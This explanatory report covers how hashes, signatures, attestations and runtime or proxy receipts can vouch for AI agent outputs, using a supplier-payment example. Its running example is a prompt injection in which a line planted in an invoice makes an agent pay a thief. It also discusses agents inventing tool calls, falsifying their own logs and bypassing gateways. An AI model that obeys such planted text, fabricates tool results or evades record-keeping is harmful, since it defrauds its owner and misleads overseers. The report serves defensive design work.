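# Attesting the integrity of AI agent outputs: how the schemes work and what they prove

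## Outputs, hashes, signatures and attestations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Agents now write code, draft reports, prepare payment files and call outside services, often without a person reading each step. Recipients of this work may want to know who released it, whether anyone altered it afterwards and how the agent produced it. The agent can give its own account, but the same model writes it, and a model that has made a mistake or followed a hostile instruction may still describe the job as done correctly. In an attestation scheme, a party or component other than the agent observes what the agent produces and signs a statement about it. These schemes rely almost entirely on techniques older than AI agents, including the hash functions, digital signatures and certificates that software publishers and banks have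 used for decades.

### From a model's text to a definite sequence of bytes

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a network request by itself, so the software around it, called the runtime, does that work. The runtime passes the model its instructions and documents, then checks the reply for a request to use a tool, such as a database query or a call to a web service. If it finds one, it makes the call and gives the result to the model as further text. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the runtime stops it.

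During this loop, the model may write a file, run a check on it and overwrite it several times. The runtime may then alter even the last version before the recipient gets it, for example by changing line endings or packing the arguments of a tool call into a structured format such as JSON. For attestation, an output is therefore the exact sequence of bytes that leaves the runtime, whether that is a file, a code change, a message or the arguments of a tool call. A recipient couldn't check those bytes against a fingerprint of an earlier, different draft.

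Suppose company A, which keeps its accounts in euros, has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads a file of invoices, one of them for 12,000 US dollars. It calls an outside currency service, which returns a rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar. The agent then writes a payment file that orders a transfer of 10,800 euros. The payment file goes to company B, a payments firm, whose agent will execute it.

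Besides the agent, three parties have a stake in that file. The owner, here company A, is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator runs the agent and its runtime. It may also be company A, or it may be a hosting firm that rents the agent to A. If a payment goes wrong, the hosting firm and A will want the file to support different accounts of what happened. Company B is the relying party, which has to decide whether to act on the file.

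B has to consider that someone may have changed an account number after the file left A, or that a stranger may have sent the file in A's name. One of the invoices may also have contained a line telling the agent to pay a different account, and the model may have followed it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Hashes and signatures protect well against alteration and impersonation, but not against prompt injection, because the file that reaches B is exactly the one A's agent wrote.

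### Hash functions

A hash function computes a short value of fixed length, the digest, from data of almost any size. The one that most attestation schemes use is SHA-256, whose digest is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Its definition is in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), NIST being the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; a 2015 reissue made no technical changes. For the three-letter message "abc" the digest is

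`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

SHA-256 gives this value for those three letters on any machine. Programmers use it to test their code, and it appears in the online collection *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* and in the sample code in *SHAs, HMAC-SHAs, and HKDF* (Eastlake and Hansen, 2011). The online collection also includes a message of about a gigabyte, whose SHA-256 digest is 64 digits long as well.

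A small change to a message produces a very different digest. In a textbook example with SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256 with a longer digest, changing the message "abc" to "cbc" changes one bit of the message and 253 of the digest's 512 bits, about as many as would differ between two unrelated digests. A recipient who knows the original's digest can therefore check a copy by hashing it and comparing the two digests. If company B knows that the payment file had digest h3 when it left A, and the file B received also hashes to h3, then B has the same file.

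Strictly, B has either the same file or a different one with the same digest. Such pairs must exist, because there are far more possible messages than digests. The function is useful because nobody can find them. NIST calls a hash function secure if it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest, or to find any two different messages with the same digest. The second requirement is harder to meet. An attacker who could construct two payment files with the same digest, one legitimate and one fraudulent, would show A the legitimate file, wait for A to vouch for h3 and send B the other. For SHA-256, the generic search for such a pair takes on the order of 2^128 attempts, far more than anyone can practically make. Its predecessor SHA-1, which the 2012 standard still includes, no longer meets the second requirement. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF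 files with the same SHA-1 digest.

A digest depends on a message's exact bytes, not its meaning. If a program along the way rewrites "10800.00" as "10800.0", the amount stays the same but the digest changes, so B's check fails. A digest can also reveal a short or predictable message, because anyone can hash likely candidates and look for a match. Microsoft's *Why is there a hash of a weak password* (2023) describes a customer who found the digest above in the Windows cryptographic libraries, where it is used for a self-test but looked like the hash of a weak password. A payment order with a known supplier and a round sum is also fairly predictable.

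In the example, h1 is the digest of the invoice file, h2 of the currency service's reply and h3 of the payment file. A digest doesn't help B much if it arrives by the same route as the data, because an attacker who can replace the payment file can also replace h3 with the new file's digest.

### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature closes that gap by tying the digest to a key. The signer has a pair of mathematically related keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Signing is a computation on the private key and the digest:

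s = Sign(private key, h3)

Company A sends B the payment file together with s. B hashes the file it received, which gives some digest h, and runs a second computation that needs only the public key:

Verify(public key, h, s) → accept or reject

If anyone has altered the file, h is not h3 and the check fails. If the attacker has recomputed the digest, a matching signature is still missing, and making one takes the private key. (EdDSA, one of the three techniques in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), takes the whole message in place of a digest. For the recipient it comes to the same thing.)

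B can also show the file and the signature to somebody else as evidence that A signed the file, because B cannot make A's signature. A court would learn little from a mark made with a secret password that A and B shared, since B could have made the mark itself. NIST calls this property of signatures non-repudiation, because the signer cannot easily disown the signature later, and names electronic funds transfer among the intended uses.

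A successful check shows only that someone or something with access to the private key ran the signing computation on these bytes. A thief who copies the key can sign any payment file, and B's check will accept it, because the thief's signatures are mathematically indistinguishable from A's. The thief can also put last month's date in a file before signing it, so once the theft is discovered, even signatures that appear to predate it are in doubt unless other evidence shows when they were made. A can announce that the key is no longer valid, but this helps only if B learns of it before paying.

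An attacker may not need to steal an agent's signing key. If the agent can request a signature at any time, an instruction planted in an invoice is enough to get a valid signature on a bad file. Much of the design of attestation schemes follows from this problem. A more ordinary version of the problem arises when one party generates a key pair for another. NIST warns that the generating party knows the private key, and others must trust it not to pose as the key's holder. A hosting firm that creates the signing key for A's agent is in this position.

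So far B has assumed that the public key is A's. But anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim to be the President of the United States. The signature will verify against the impostor's own public key. The usual remedy is a certificate, a small file that names a public key and its holder. A certification authority signs the certificate after obtaining proof of the holder's identity. B checks that signature with the authority's public key, which B already has, typically because it came with an operating system or browser.

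The authority must also check that the applicant holds the private key. Otherwise a dishonest company could get its name attached to A's public key and then claim to be the source of messages that A signed. NIST therefore separates verification, the mathematical check, from validation, which adds these assurances about the key and its holder. The distinction is easy to miss because software tends to show one green tick for both. Even a fully validated certificate identifies only the key's holder, so B learns from A's certificate that the key belongs to company A, but not which agent asked for the signature or which model was running.

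All this depends on signature algorithms, whose security came into question in early December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that their researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). They have not named the algorithms. US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. The experts cited in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised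 moving quickly.

After a briefing on the discoveries, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that they affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That would include every method in the 2023 signature standard, which has RSA and two elliptic-curve methods, ECDSA and EdDSA. The discoveries are already affecting certificates. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certification authority keys of one common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Separate work from Anthropic describes a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of those standards, but The Hacker News reports that an independent panel judged that the attack needs far more computing power than is available.

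The danger for signatures is forgery, although most of the public discussion has been about secrecy and adversaries who store encrypted traffic now to read it later. If a signature scheme breaks in 2028, anyone will be able to produce a payment file with A's apparent signature and a 2026 date. A company that wants signed records to stand up in a dispute years from now should sign them with a post-quantum algorithm or have independent proof that they existed before the break, and preferably do both.

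### Attestations

A signature on h3 ties the payment file to A's key but doesn't show what A meant by signing. A might have meant that its agent wrote the file, that an accountant approved it, or that a scanner found no malware in it. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing the software supply chain, explains that a raw signature carries a single bit of information, whose meaning the signer and verifier must agree on beforehand, and that each further meaning requires a new set of keys. To distinguish these three meanings, A would need three sets of keys, and B would have to keep track of what each set means.

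In an attestation, the signed text includes the claim being made. SLSA defines a software attestation as an authenticated statement about a software artefact, and the same definition works for anything an agent produces. For the payment file, the statement might read: "A file with digest h3 left the payment agent's runtime at 09:14 on 5 December 2026. The agent had read a file with digest h1 and received a reply with digest h2." The attester, which is the party or component that observed this, signs the whole statement. B, or a verifier working for B, checks the signature, hashes the payment file and compares the result with h3. The claim is worth reading only if the signature is valid and the digests match. The attester can make any number of different claims with one key, and B can write rules about them, such as refusing any payment file whose attestation lacks the digest of a currency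 reply.

The signature on an attestation shows who made the claim. Whether the claim is true depends on what the attester could observe and whether it reported honestly. Cryptography applied to the finished record can't make up for what the attester couldn't observe. For example, an attester that monitors files leaving the runtime can attest to h3 and the time, but not to whether 10,800 euros was the right sum to pay.

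"Attestation" can also mean remote attestation, in which a machine sends a signed report of the software it is running. The subject of that report is the machine, rather than a file as in SLSA.

Logs, audits and watermarks are described in similar terms. A log is a running record of events that the operator usually keeps itself, and an operator who can add entries can often change existing ones. An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation by people, normally after the fact. Auditors may use attestations as evidence, but they deliver a judgement. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the output itself, for example a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words, from which a detector can infer that a particular model probably wrote the text. A watermark can survive small edits, so it is a poor way to detect them, and a payment file made up of account numbers and amounts has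 almost no room for one.

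## What an attestation of an output claims

Company B might ask for proof of the payment file's "integrity" and mean any of six things:

1. The bytes are unchanged, so the file B holds is the one with digest h3.
2. A named party released them, here company A's runtime.
3. A stated process made them: a particular model, working from particular instructions, read the invoices and called the currency service.
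4. Someone entitled to spend A's money authorised the payment.
5. A stated check ran on the file, for example a comparison of each account number with A's list of suppliers.
6. What the file says is true, or safe to act on. A does owe this supplier 10,800 euros, and the account is the supplier's.

In the strict sense, integrity means only that the bytes are unchanged. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the absence of unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss, and excludes whether the information is right. It covers accuracy in a separate entry, "correctness integrity", and warns that the term is neither well known nor precisely defined. This report uses the word "correctness" instead, and the last claim on the list covers it.

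### What evidence each claim needs

A signature over h3 lets B check whether the bytes are unchanged, provided that B has A's real public key. This test is stricter than the glossary's definition requires, which concerns only unauthorised and accidental changes. Any edit changes the digest, including one that A and B had agreed on.

The same signature, together with a certificate, is good evidence that A released the file, but B also needs a list of keys that strangers cannot add to and some evidence of the file's age. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe a scheme in which the operator's runtime signs a hash of each output it releases. They point out that if anyone can enrol a key, B cannot tell an impostor from a legitimate operator. Age matters because, as Shirey notes, data with a proven origin may come from any time in the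 past. Last month's payment file still verifies today, and an attacker who resends it may get the supplier paid twice. The runtime in Liu and Yu's scheme therefore signs an expiry time and a random number along with the hash, and a verifier that keeps a list of the numbers it has seen can refuse a repeat.

Signatures are much weaker evidence for a claim about how an output was produced. *Witnessd* (2026), a proposal for proving how someone produced a document, imagines a signer, Alice, who has a language model write a text, then invents a series of earlier drafts and signs a hash of each one. Every signature is valid even though the history is false. An agent's runtime can provide better evidence because it carries out the tool calls itself. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the runtime sign a receipt for every tool call, with hashes of its input and output, using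 a key that the model cannot reach. If the model reports a call it never made, no receipt will match it. But many runtimes send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, and these can record which model they requested but not which one answered. Even a perfect record of the process has limits because, according to *AI Identity* (2026), provenance cannot prove why an agent acts as it does, or that its behaviour matches what its principal intended.

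To confirm that the payment was authorised, B needs a permission covering this payee and amount, signed by a person with authority over A's money rather than by the runtime. B also has to check that the file falls within that permission. A general permission for the agent to send payment files is weak evidence that any one file was authorised. Liu and Yu observe that a credential records what was permitted when it was issued, and that a prompt injection can change what the agent does after the authorisation check has succeeded.

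Whoever runs a check can sign a statement that names the check, the digest of the file and the result, but B still has to know how good the check is. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe their system, which proves that a safety filter ran on an agent's response. One of the filters they tried caught 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. They warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

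No signature can show that the contents are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of signed image metadata, which can be cryptographically valid even when it lists a human as the maker of a picture that a model generated. Different statements need different evidence. B can check the sum in the payment file without relying on a signature, because 12,000 times 0.90 is 10,800. To check whether A owes the money, B would need purchase orders and delivery notes, and the supplier's bank knows whose account it is. An accountant could sign a statement that the amount is right. B would still be relying on the accountant's word, but could hold the accountant responsible if it was wrong.

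### Five hard cases

Suppose the agent follows an instruction planted in an invoice and puts a thief's account number in the payment file, which the runtime then signs. The bytes are unchanged, A's runtime did release them, and the model did read the invoices and call the currency service, but the file is still an instruction to pay a thief. Whether A authorised the payment depends on how A worded its permission. If the permission covers only accounts on a supplier list, B can see that the thief's account is not on it. If it covers any payment up to 20,000 euros, it covers this one too.

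Liu and Yu considered this case and claim very little about it. They assume that the model and everything it reads may be malicious, and they trust only the runtime, its signing key, the register of operators and the verifier's software. If an attacker steers the model, the runtime still signs the result, and the record is accurate because it only has to show which bytes the runtime released. They write that "a signature cannot establish that an output was benign", and they leave prevention to separate controls that act before release. They describe their records as evidence for an investigation after an incident, but Company B needs more than that because it has to decide before it pays.

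The opposite problem occurs when middleware, the software that relays messages between systems, rewrites the file's JSON so that the amount comes before the payee. B's check then fails even though the payment is the same. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, describes a signature over a file's bytes as the hardest kind to forge but unable to survive re-encoding. B cannot tell a harmless rewrite from a swapped account number by comparing digests. A can avoid the problem by having the relay pass on the original bytes, or both companies can hash an agreed standard form of the data, known as a canonical encoding. If B's staff instead override failed checks by hand, and nearly all the failures are reordered fields, they will eventually override a failure caused by a real change to the payment.

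When a reply is streamed, a valid signature may not show that the reply is complete. B's agent asks A's agent to confirm the order, and A's agent streams back: "The amount and the account are correct. Do not pay before Monday." The connection drops, or somebody cuts it, before the second sentence arrives. If A's runtime signs the whole reply at the end, B has half a reply and no signature, which is safe as long as B's agent waits for the signature before acting. If the runtime signs each piece separately, every piece that B received will verify even though the reply is incomplete.

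Shirey distinguishes a datagram integrity service, which protects each packet on its own, from a stream integrity service, which also protects the sequence against insertion, reordering and deletion. To provide stream integrity, the runtime has to sign a position number with each piece of output and mark the last one. Without the end mark, a reply that someone has cut short looks the same as a short reply. The record format in Liu and Yu has labels for individual pieces of output, but their prototype has no sequence numbers, and they list ordering as not implemented. Numbering can't help if the model reaches its length limit and stops after the first sentence, because the runtime signs and releases the shortened reply and B receives exactly what A sent.

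Suppose a person changes 10,800 to 19,800 after the runtime has signed the file. B's check fails, as it should. It also fails if the person is A's accountant correcting a real mistake. The accountant can fix this by signing a new statement that the corrected file, with digest h4, replaces the one with digest h3. Having the runtime sign again would be quicker, but it would falsely attest that the corrected file came from the agent.

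In the false exchange rate example, the currency service returns 0.90 when the true rate is 0.85, and A overpays by 600 euros. Nobody tampers with the reply in transit, so every signature verifies, and the sum is right for the rate the agent received. Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt containing hashes of the request and the reply. The receipt wouldn't guarantee that the rate is correct, but it would make it hard for the currency company to deny having sent it. It would also expose a hosting firm that had altered the rate on the way to the model, because the hash in the receipt would not match h2. A would have to keep a copy of the reply, because the rate can't be recovered from the hashes.

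### Tying the content to its sources

Some researchers want attestations to cover the content of an output as well. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is a new collaboration that includes the University of Cambridge and has initial funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, published in November 2026, starts with the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A potential supplier's agent replies that its parts meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are stable. A signature on that reply would identify who was making the claims. CCTI also wants the claims to be checkable, using attestations that bind data to its source and proofs that combine those attestations without disclosing confidential records.

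In *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, Kleppmann (2026) gives the example of a company that wants to prove its steel is low-carbon. The company downloads its bank transactions and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that the list came from the bank. It links each transaction to a digital invoice with product and emissions data. The records then show that it bought a lot of renewable electricity and green hydrogen, and no coke. The company uses these records in a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement follows from certain data without revealing the data. The same proof could also include signed sensor readings, authenticated emails and certificates from inspection bodies.

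The customer still has to trust each source. Kleppmann notes that the customer must trust the bank's certificate, and that the company must prove it isn't reselling another producer's high-emissions steel. A second bank account would also be a problem, because the records can support a claim that the company bought no coke only if they include all its purchases. CCTI is working on what the glossary calls source integrity, which is confidence in data based on the trustworthiness of its sources and of the procedures for handling it. Source integrity assures more than that the bytes are unchanged, but it doesn't establish that the data is correct.

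It would help with some of the hard cases. B could refuse any payment file unless A proves that the account number came from the supplier's bank, or from a register that A drew up before the invoice arrived. A would have no such proof for an account number that an attacker planted in an invoice. The false rate is harder to catch, because the attested source is wrong. B would have to compare the rate with a second source, such as a central bank's published rates.

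All of this is at an early stage. CCTI calls its central idea a hypothesis, and Kleppmann wrote in October that the team was just getting started. The team plans to build prototypes with language models and measure how far such proofs help agents that don't trust each other to reach agreement. The same ARIA programme also supports work on "self-proving" models, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as learning to produce checkable proofs alongside their answers. Such a proof might cover the multiplication in the payment file, but a model can't prove from the file that 0.90 was the right rate.

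### False assurance

If B's staff take a valid signature to mean that a file is safe to pay, they may be worse off with attestations than without them. Software publishers faced this problem in 2026. On 11 May, attackers got hostile code into the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious package files with valid attestations. The attestations listed the correct source repository and build workflow, and SLSA (2026) acknowledges that they were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, concluded that "has provenance" no longer means "not malicious". Three weeks later, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's account and published at least 32 malicious packages, again with valid provenance. Together, those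 packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

The SLSA project replies that provenance records evidence, and that a recipient's policy decides whether the evidence is good enough. It also disputes reports that TanStack's build platform met SLSA's third security level, which requires isolation between builds, and argues that a platform with that isolation would have prevented this attack. But it concedes that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted pipeline, the evidence can be accurate and no policy on the attestation will help. A rule that accepted only the expected builder would have let the TanStack packages through. Both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, though, and an alert on packages from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. An agent that has followed a planted instruction is much like that pipeline, so B also needs checks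 that don't depend on the attestation.

Liu and Yu defend attestations on other grounds, as a means of attribution and targeted revocation after an output turns out to be bad. After the theft, A and B can each verify that the thief's account number was already in the file when A's runtime released it. If the attestation includes h1, they can look for other payment files the agent made from the same invoices and stop any that B hasn't paid yet. If the problem is limited to one operator, B can reject that operator's key and keep dealing with everyone else. Without signed records, B might have to suspend every payment from A while people review logs that the hosting firm could have edited.

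Revoking a key helps when the key has been stolen or the runtime compromised, but not after a prompt injection. In that case the key is still secret, and the runtime would sign the next bad file with a new key, so A has to block the invoice or restrict what the agent can do with it. The prototype in Liu and Yu also revokes a key at only one verifier at a time and has no lasting way to notify the others. The record leads investigators to A's runtime and perhaps to the invoice, but it may not identify whoever planted the line, because that person may have signed nothing.

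These benefits justify keeping the records, even though the objection is right about how people read them. B can address much of the objection in its own rules. For example, B might accept a payment file into the queue on a valid signature, but make the payment only if the account number also comes from the supplier register. B's staff could see "Released by company A at 09:14. Account not checked." on the screen instead of a green tick.

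## Why the attester is kept apart from the agent

After the theft, A and B can rely on the record of what was in the payment file because the runtime, not the model, wrote it. If the model had kept the record, the planted line could have caused it to enter the supplier's real account number while paying the thief. A record is evidence about a party only if that party could not have falsified it. An agent that keeps its own record can omit, alter or invent entries when it malfunctions or an attacker controls it, so the record has to come from outside the agent.

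### The argument against self-attestation

Taken literally, the premise about evidence is too strong. Courts admit companies' own books, and an agent's entry "I paid the wrong account" would be well worth reading. A better version compares two probabilities:

weight of the entry "paid the supplier" = P(entry | the agent paid the supplier) / P(entry | the agent paid someone else)

An honest, working agent almost never makes this entry falsely, so the ratio is large and the entry is strong evidence. If an attacker controls the agent, the agent makes the entry whether or not it is true, so the ratio is 1 and B learns nothing. An admission is still strong evidence in that case, since an attacker has little reason to invent one. B doesn't know which kind of agent it is dealing with, which is why it wanted the record.

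Agents sometimes make false log entries even when they are not under attack, because language models sometimes report tool calls they never made. Figuera adds prompt injection, hijacked tool calls and ordinary bugs as causes, and argues that the code that misbehaves is also the code that writes the trace. This is true of a log the model writes, but not necessarily of one the runtime writes, because a planted instruction changes the model's text while the runtime's logging code keeps recording calls as before. The argument does apply to the runtime's log if the agent has a command line on the machine where the runtime stores its logs or its key, as many coding agents do, or if the operator rewrites the logs before the owner sees them.

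*The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, an essay on agents inside companies, argues that a central log store where nobody can edit the entries, which security teams often request along with more logging, protects an entry only after it arrives. If the agent's platform generated a false entry, the store preserves it. Signing has the same limit when the agent holds the key.

The essay also argues that human employees leave traces in door systems, mail servers and file systems that they don't control, whereas an agent can make ten tool calls in two seconds through one platform that keeps one log. This overstates the difference, because the currency service and company B keep logs too. But those logs are scattered among other companies and usually unsigned, and A may have no right to see them.

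Figuera turns the argument into five requirements for a record of an agent's action:

1. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge it, even with full control of the runtime.
2. The owner can verify it independently, using only public infrastructure and the owner's own keys.
3. Whoever runs the public infrastructure that stores or carries it cannot read it.
4. It comes from a party that was present when the action occurred and is structurally separate from the agent.
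5. The owner can retrieve it afterwards, even if the agent is unavailable or compromised.

In May 2026 Figuera found no existing system that met all five requirements. The requirement about forgery is the most demanding, because it rules out any signer the operator controls, including the runtime and any proxy the operator runs. This requirement suits an owner who rents an agent from a hosting firm and doesn't trust the firm. An owner who runs the agent in-house and worries mainly about prompt injection could accept a much weaker one.

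### Notaries, auditors and flight recorders

Both works draw on older institutions. Figuera traces the idea of an independent record-keeper to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, which named witnesses sealed in clay, and then to notaries and court reporters. A notary typically checks who signed a document, not whether its contents are true, and an attester similarly checks bytes without judging whether what they say is true. But a notary has no stake in the deal, while the services that Figuera wants as witnesses do. The currency company, for example, would rather not leave proof that it quoted a wrong rate. Its receipt is more like a shop receipt, which is useful in a dispute because the shop and the customer want different things.

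Financial audit is a weaker precedent for separating the attester from the agent than *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest* suggests. The essay cites Enron as a company whose internal records were fiction, but Enron also had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved its accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. The US Congress responded in part by restricting what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. A signer can be a separate firm and still depend on the operator for income, as anyone who sells attestation services to operators will.

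An attester is most like a flight recorder, which sits in the aircraft and automatically records its instruments and controls but does not fly it. On many airliners a pilot can cut the recorder's power by pulling a circuit breaker, contrary to the essay's claim that the pilot cannot disable it. The recorder belongs to the airline, which is the operator. Its data is credible after a crash partly because accident investigators take custody of it. An operator's own proxy could gain some of the same credibility if the operator promptly handed the proxy's records to someone else.

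### Four questions about separation

Arrangements described as "separate from the agent" can differ in who observes the action, who holds the signing key, who fills in the fields of the record, and who can stop a record from being made.

Vendors mostly advertise where they keep the key. In *Mediator Receipts*, Waldrep tells buyers to ask where the key is and how that place relates to the agent's process. Waldrep develops Pipelock, a proxy that inspects agents' traffic and applies security rules to it. The advice is good, but a separate key isn't enough if the agent supplies the content being signed. Agent Receipts, an open protocol for signed records of tool calls, shows why. In *agent-receipts-daemon* (2026), released in May, a single background process owns the key. Other programs send it descriptions of events, and it records which local process sent each one, puts the description in a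 standard form and signs it. A proxy that carried the tool call has observed what it describes, but when the sender is code inside the agent, the background process signs whatever the agent reports, so the agent can add false entries even though it can't rewrite old ones.

In Liu and Yu's scheme, the agent neither holds the key nor fills in the signed fields. Other formats let the agent fill in some fields of a signed record. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, specifies a receipt in which a proxy records the tool's name and the proxy's decision, but the agent may supply a label that groups receipts into rounds of work. Farley warns that a malicious agent could set a misleading label, and that the signature protects the label from alteration but doesn't show that it is accurate. Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, sorts claims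 about an agent by whether the receiving infrastructure observed them, a runtime or gateway signed them, an outside provider confirmed them, or the agent declared them. The system records separately whether anyone has checked the signature, so a claim isn't treated as verified just because it comes from a respectable provider.

An agent can avoid leaving a record if it can reach a service without going through the attester. Pidlisnyi specifies a gateway through which an agent's sensitive calls must pass, but concedes that the agent can bypass it unless the gateway alone holds the credentials for the target service. If A's gateway has the only password to B's payment interface, every payment order must pass through it. If the agent's configuration file also contains the password, the agent can send an order directly to B, and the gateway's records may be accurate but omit that order.

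Somebody can also delete a record after the attester has made it. Many formats include each record's digest in the next record, so deleting one from the middle breaks the chain. Farley points out that deleting records from the end doesn't break it, and that the latest record is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. To detect this, the verifier needs a signed count of the records, stored where the operator can't rewrite it.

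### What each position withstands

The signer usually sits in one of six places, which the table ranks roughly by the threats they withstand. An independent witness here means a party outside the operator's control that carries or watches the agent's traffic.

| Who signs | The model invents a tool result | An attacker controls the agent's process | The operator lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Fails | Fails | Fails |
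| Its runtime | Holds | Fails if that process can reach the key | Fails |
| A separate proxy run by the operator | Holds | Holds for traffic through the proxy | Fails |
| The service called | Holds | Holds for calls to that service | Holds unless the service colludes |
| An independent witness | Holds for traffic it sees | Holds for traffic it sees | Holds for traffic it sees |
| Hardware protecting a runtime or proxy | Holds | Holds if the agent runs outside the protected part | The operator can't secretly swap the program, but can switch it off |

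A signer cannot record an action it did not observe, wherever it is placed, and no placement would have revealed that the true exchange rate was 0.85.

### Signing in the runtime

The least demanding useful separation is between the model and its runtime. Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* makes the most detailed case for it, using a system called NabaOS. Each tool call's receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and a few facts, such as names and prices, that the runtime extracts from the output. The model gets the output and the receipt number.

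A standing prompt instructs the model to label every claim in its answer with a category, such as a direct tool result, an inference, a citation of an outside source, or a report of finding nothing. The categories come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge. A checking program then compares the claims with the receipts. If the model's answer to A gave the currency service's result as 0.92, the program would find 0.90 in the receipt and flag the claim.

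Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed agent responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did worse on inferences that the model presented as facts (82.3%) and on sources that the model had never fetched (78.4%). It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative in the comparison, a classifier that checks the text for signs of invention, detected 68%, with false alarms on 10%.

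The paper's overall detection rate is 91%, but the six kinds of error appear equally often in the test and their detection rates average 87%. Checking for a receipt should always expose an invented call, so the 5.8% that were missed probably come from the step before, in which the program works out what the model is claiming. The planted errors were the same six kinds that the checker looks for, and Basu accepts that real ones may be subtler. Depending on the model, the labelling prompt was followed 85% to 92% of the time, and the system treats an unlabelled response as having no support. Still, the result makes sense, because it is easier to compare a claim with a stored record of the tool's output than to guess from the prose whether the model made something up.

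The paper compares receipts with zero-knowledge proofs that a model ran correctly. In the systems it cites, these proofs take minutes per query. The more serious objection is that a model can run exactly as specified and still invent a tool result, so the proof would be valid even though the result was invented. A receipt can expose the invented result, but it can't show which model was running.

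The design "signs" receipts with HMAC, a hash keyed with a shared secret, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is fine for the case Basu has in mind, a personal assistant whose user relies on the same runtime, but a recipient like company B needs a true digital signature.

The other weakness is that the HMAC doesn't cover everything the checker relies on. In the published receipt format, it covers the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the result count or the extracted facts, although the paper lists the count among the protected fields. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the HMAC. Only someone who had kept the tool's raw output could detect the change, by hashing that output and counting the results again.

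Neither repair would help against a dishonest operator. The hosting firm controls the runtime and its key, so it can make a valid receipt for a call that never happened. Figuera correctly raises this objection, though stopping a dishonest operator was never a stated aim of the design. A runtime also can't sign for calls it doesn't make. When an autonomous agent browses the web inside another company's system, Basu falls back on fetching the cited pages again and repeating the calculations. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds and checks the answer, but it doesn't show how the agent reached it.

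### A separate signer under the same operator

Moving the key out of the agent's process protects the key from an attacker who has taken over that process. Waldrep imagines an auditor asking how a company knows that its agent didn't sign a receipt for "access denied" when the agent had gained access. The company can only answer that it trusts the agent, unless a separate proxy holds the key, in which case the agent could not have signed the receipt.

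This moves trust from the agent to the proxy rather than removing it, which is worthwhile because the proxy is easier to trust. The proxy follows fixed rules, doesn't take instructions from invoices, and behaves the same way when the operator switches to a new model. But it can still have bugs, and it constantly handles hostile traffic. Waldrep warns that running it under the same user account as the agent defeats the separation, because an attacker who controls the agent can then reach the proxy's memory and files. Pipelock doesn't enforce the separation itself, so the operator has to run the proxy under a separate user account or in a separate container or virtual machine.

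A separate signer also makes the system harder to run. All the agent's traffic has to pass through it, and it needs its own key management and security review. The signer can fail, so the operator has to decide whether the agent should then stop or continue unrecorded. A payments company should probably stop the agent.

The delay is small by comparison. In a test by Liu and Yu, 30 tasks that passed between agents took an average of 813 milliseconds with signed evidence and 771 without it. In their cloud test, issuing a record took under 4 milliseconds, but that figure excludes any separate key-management service, which would add a network round trip for each signature.

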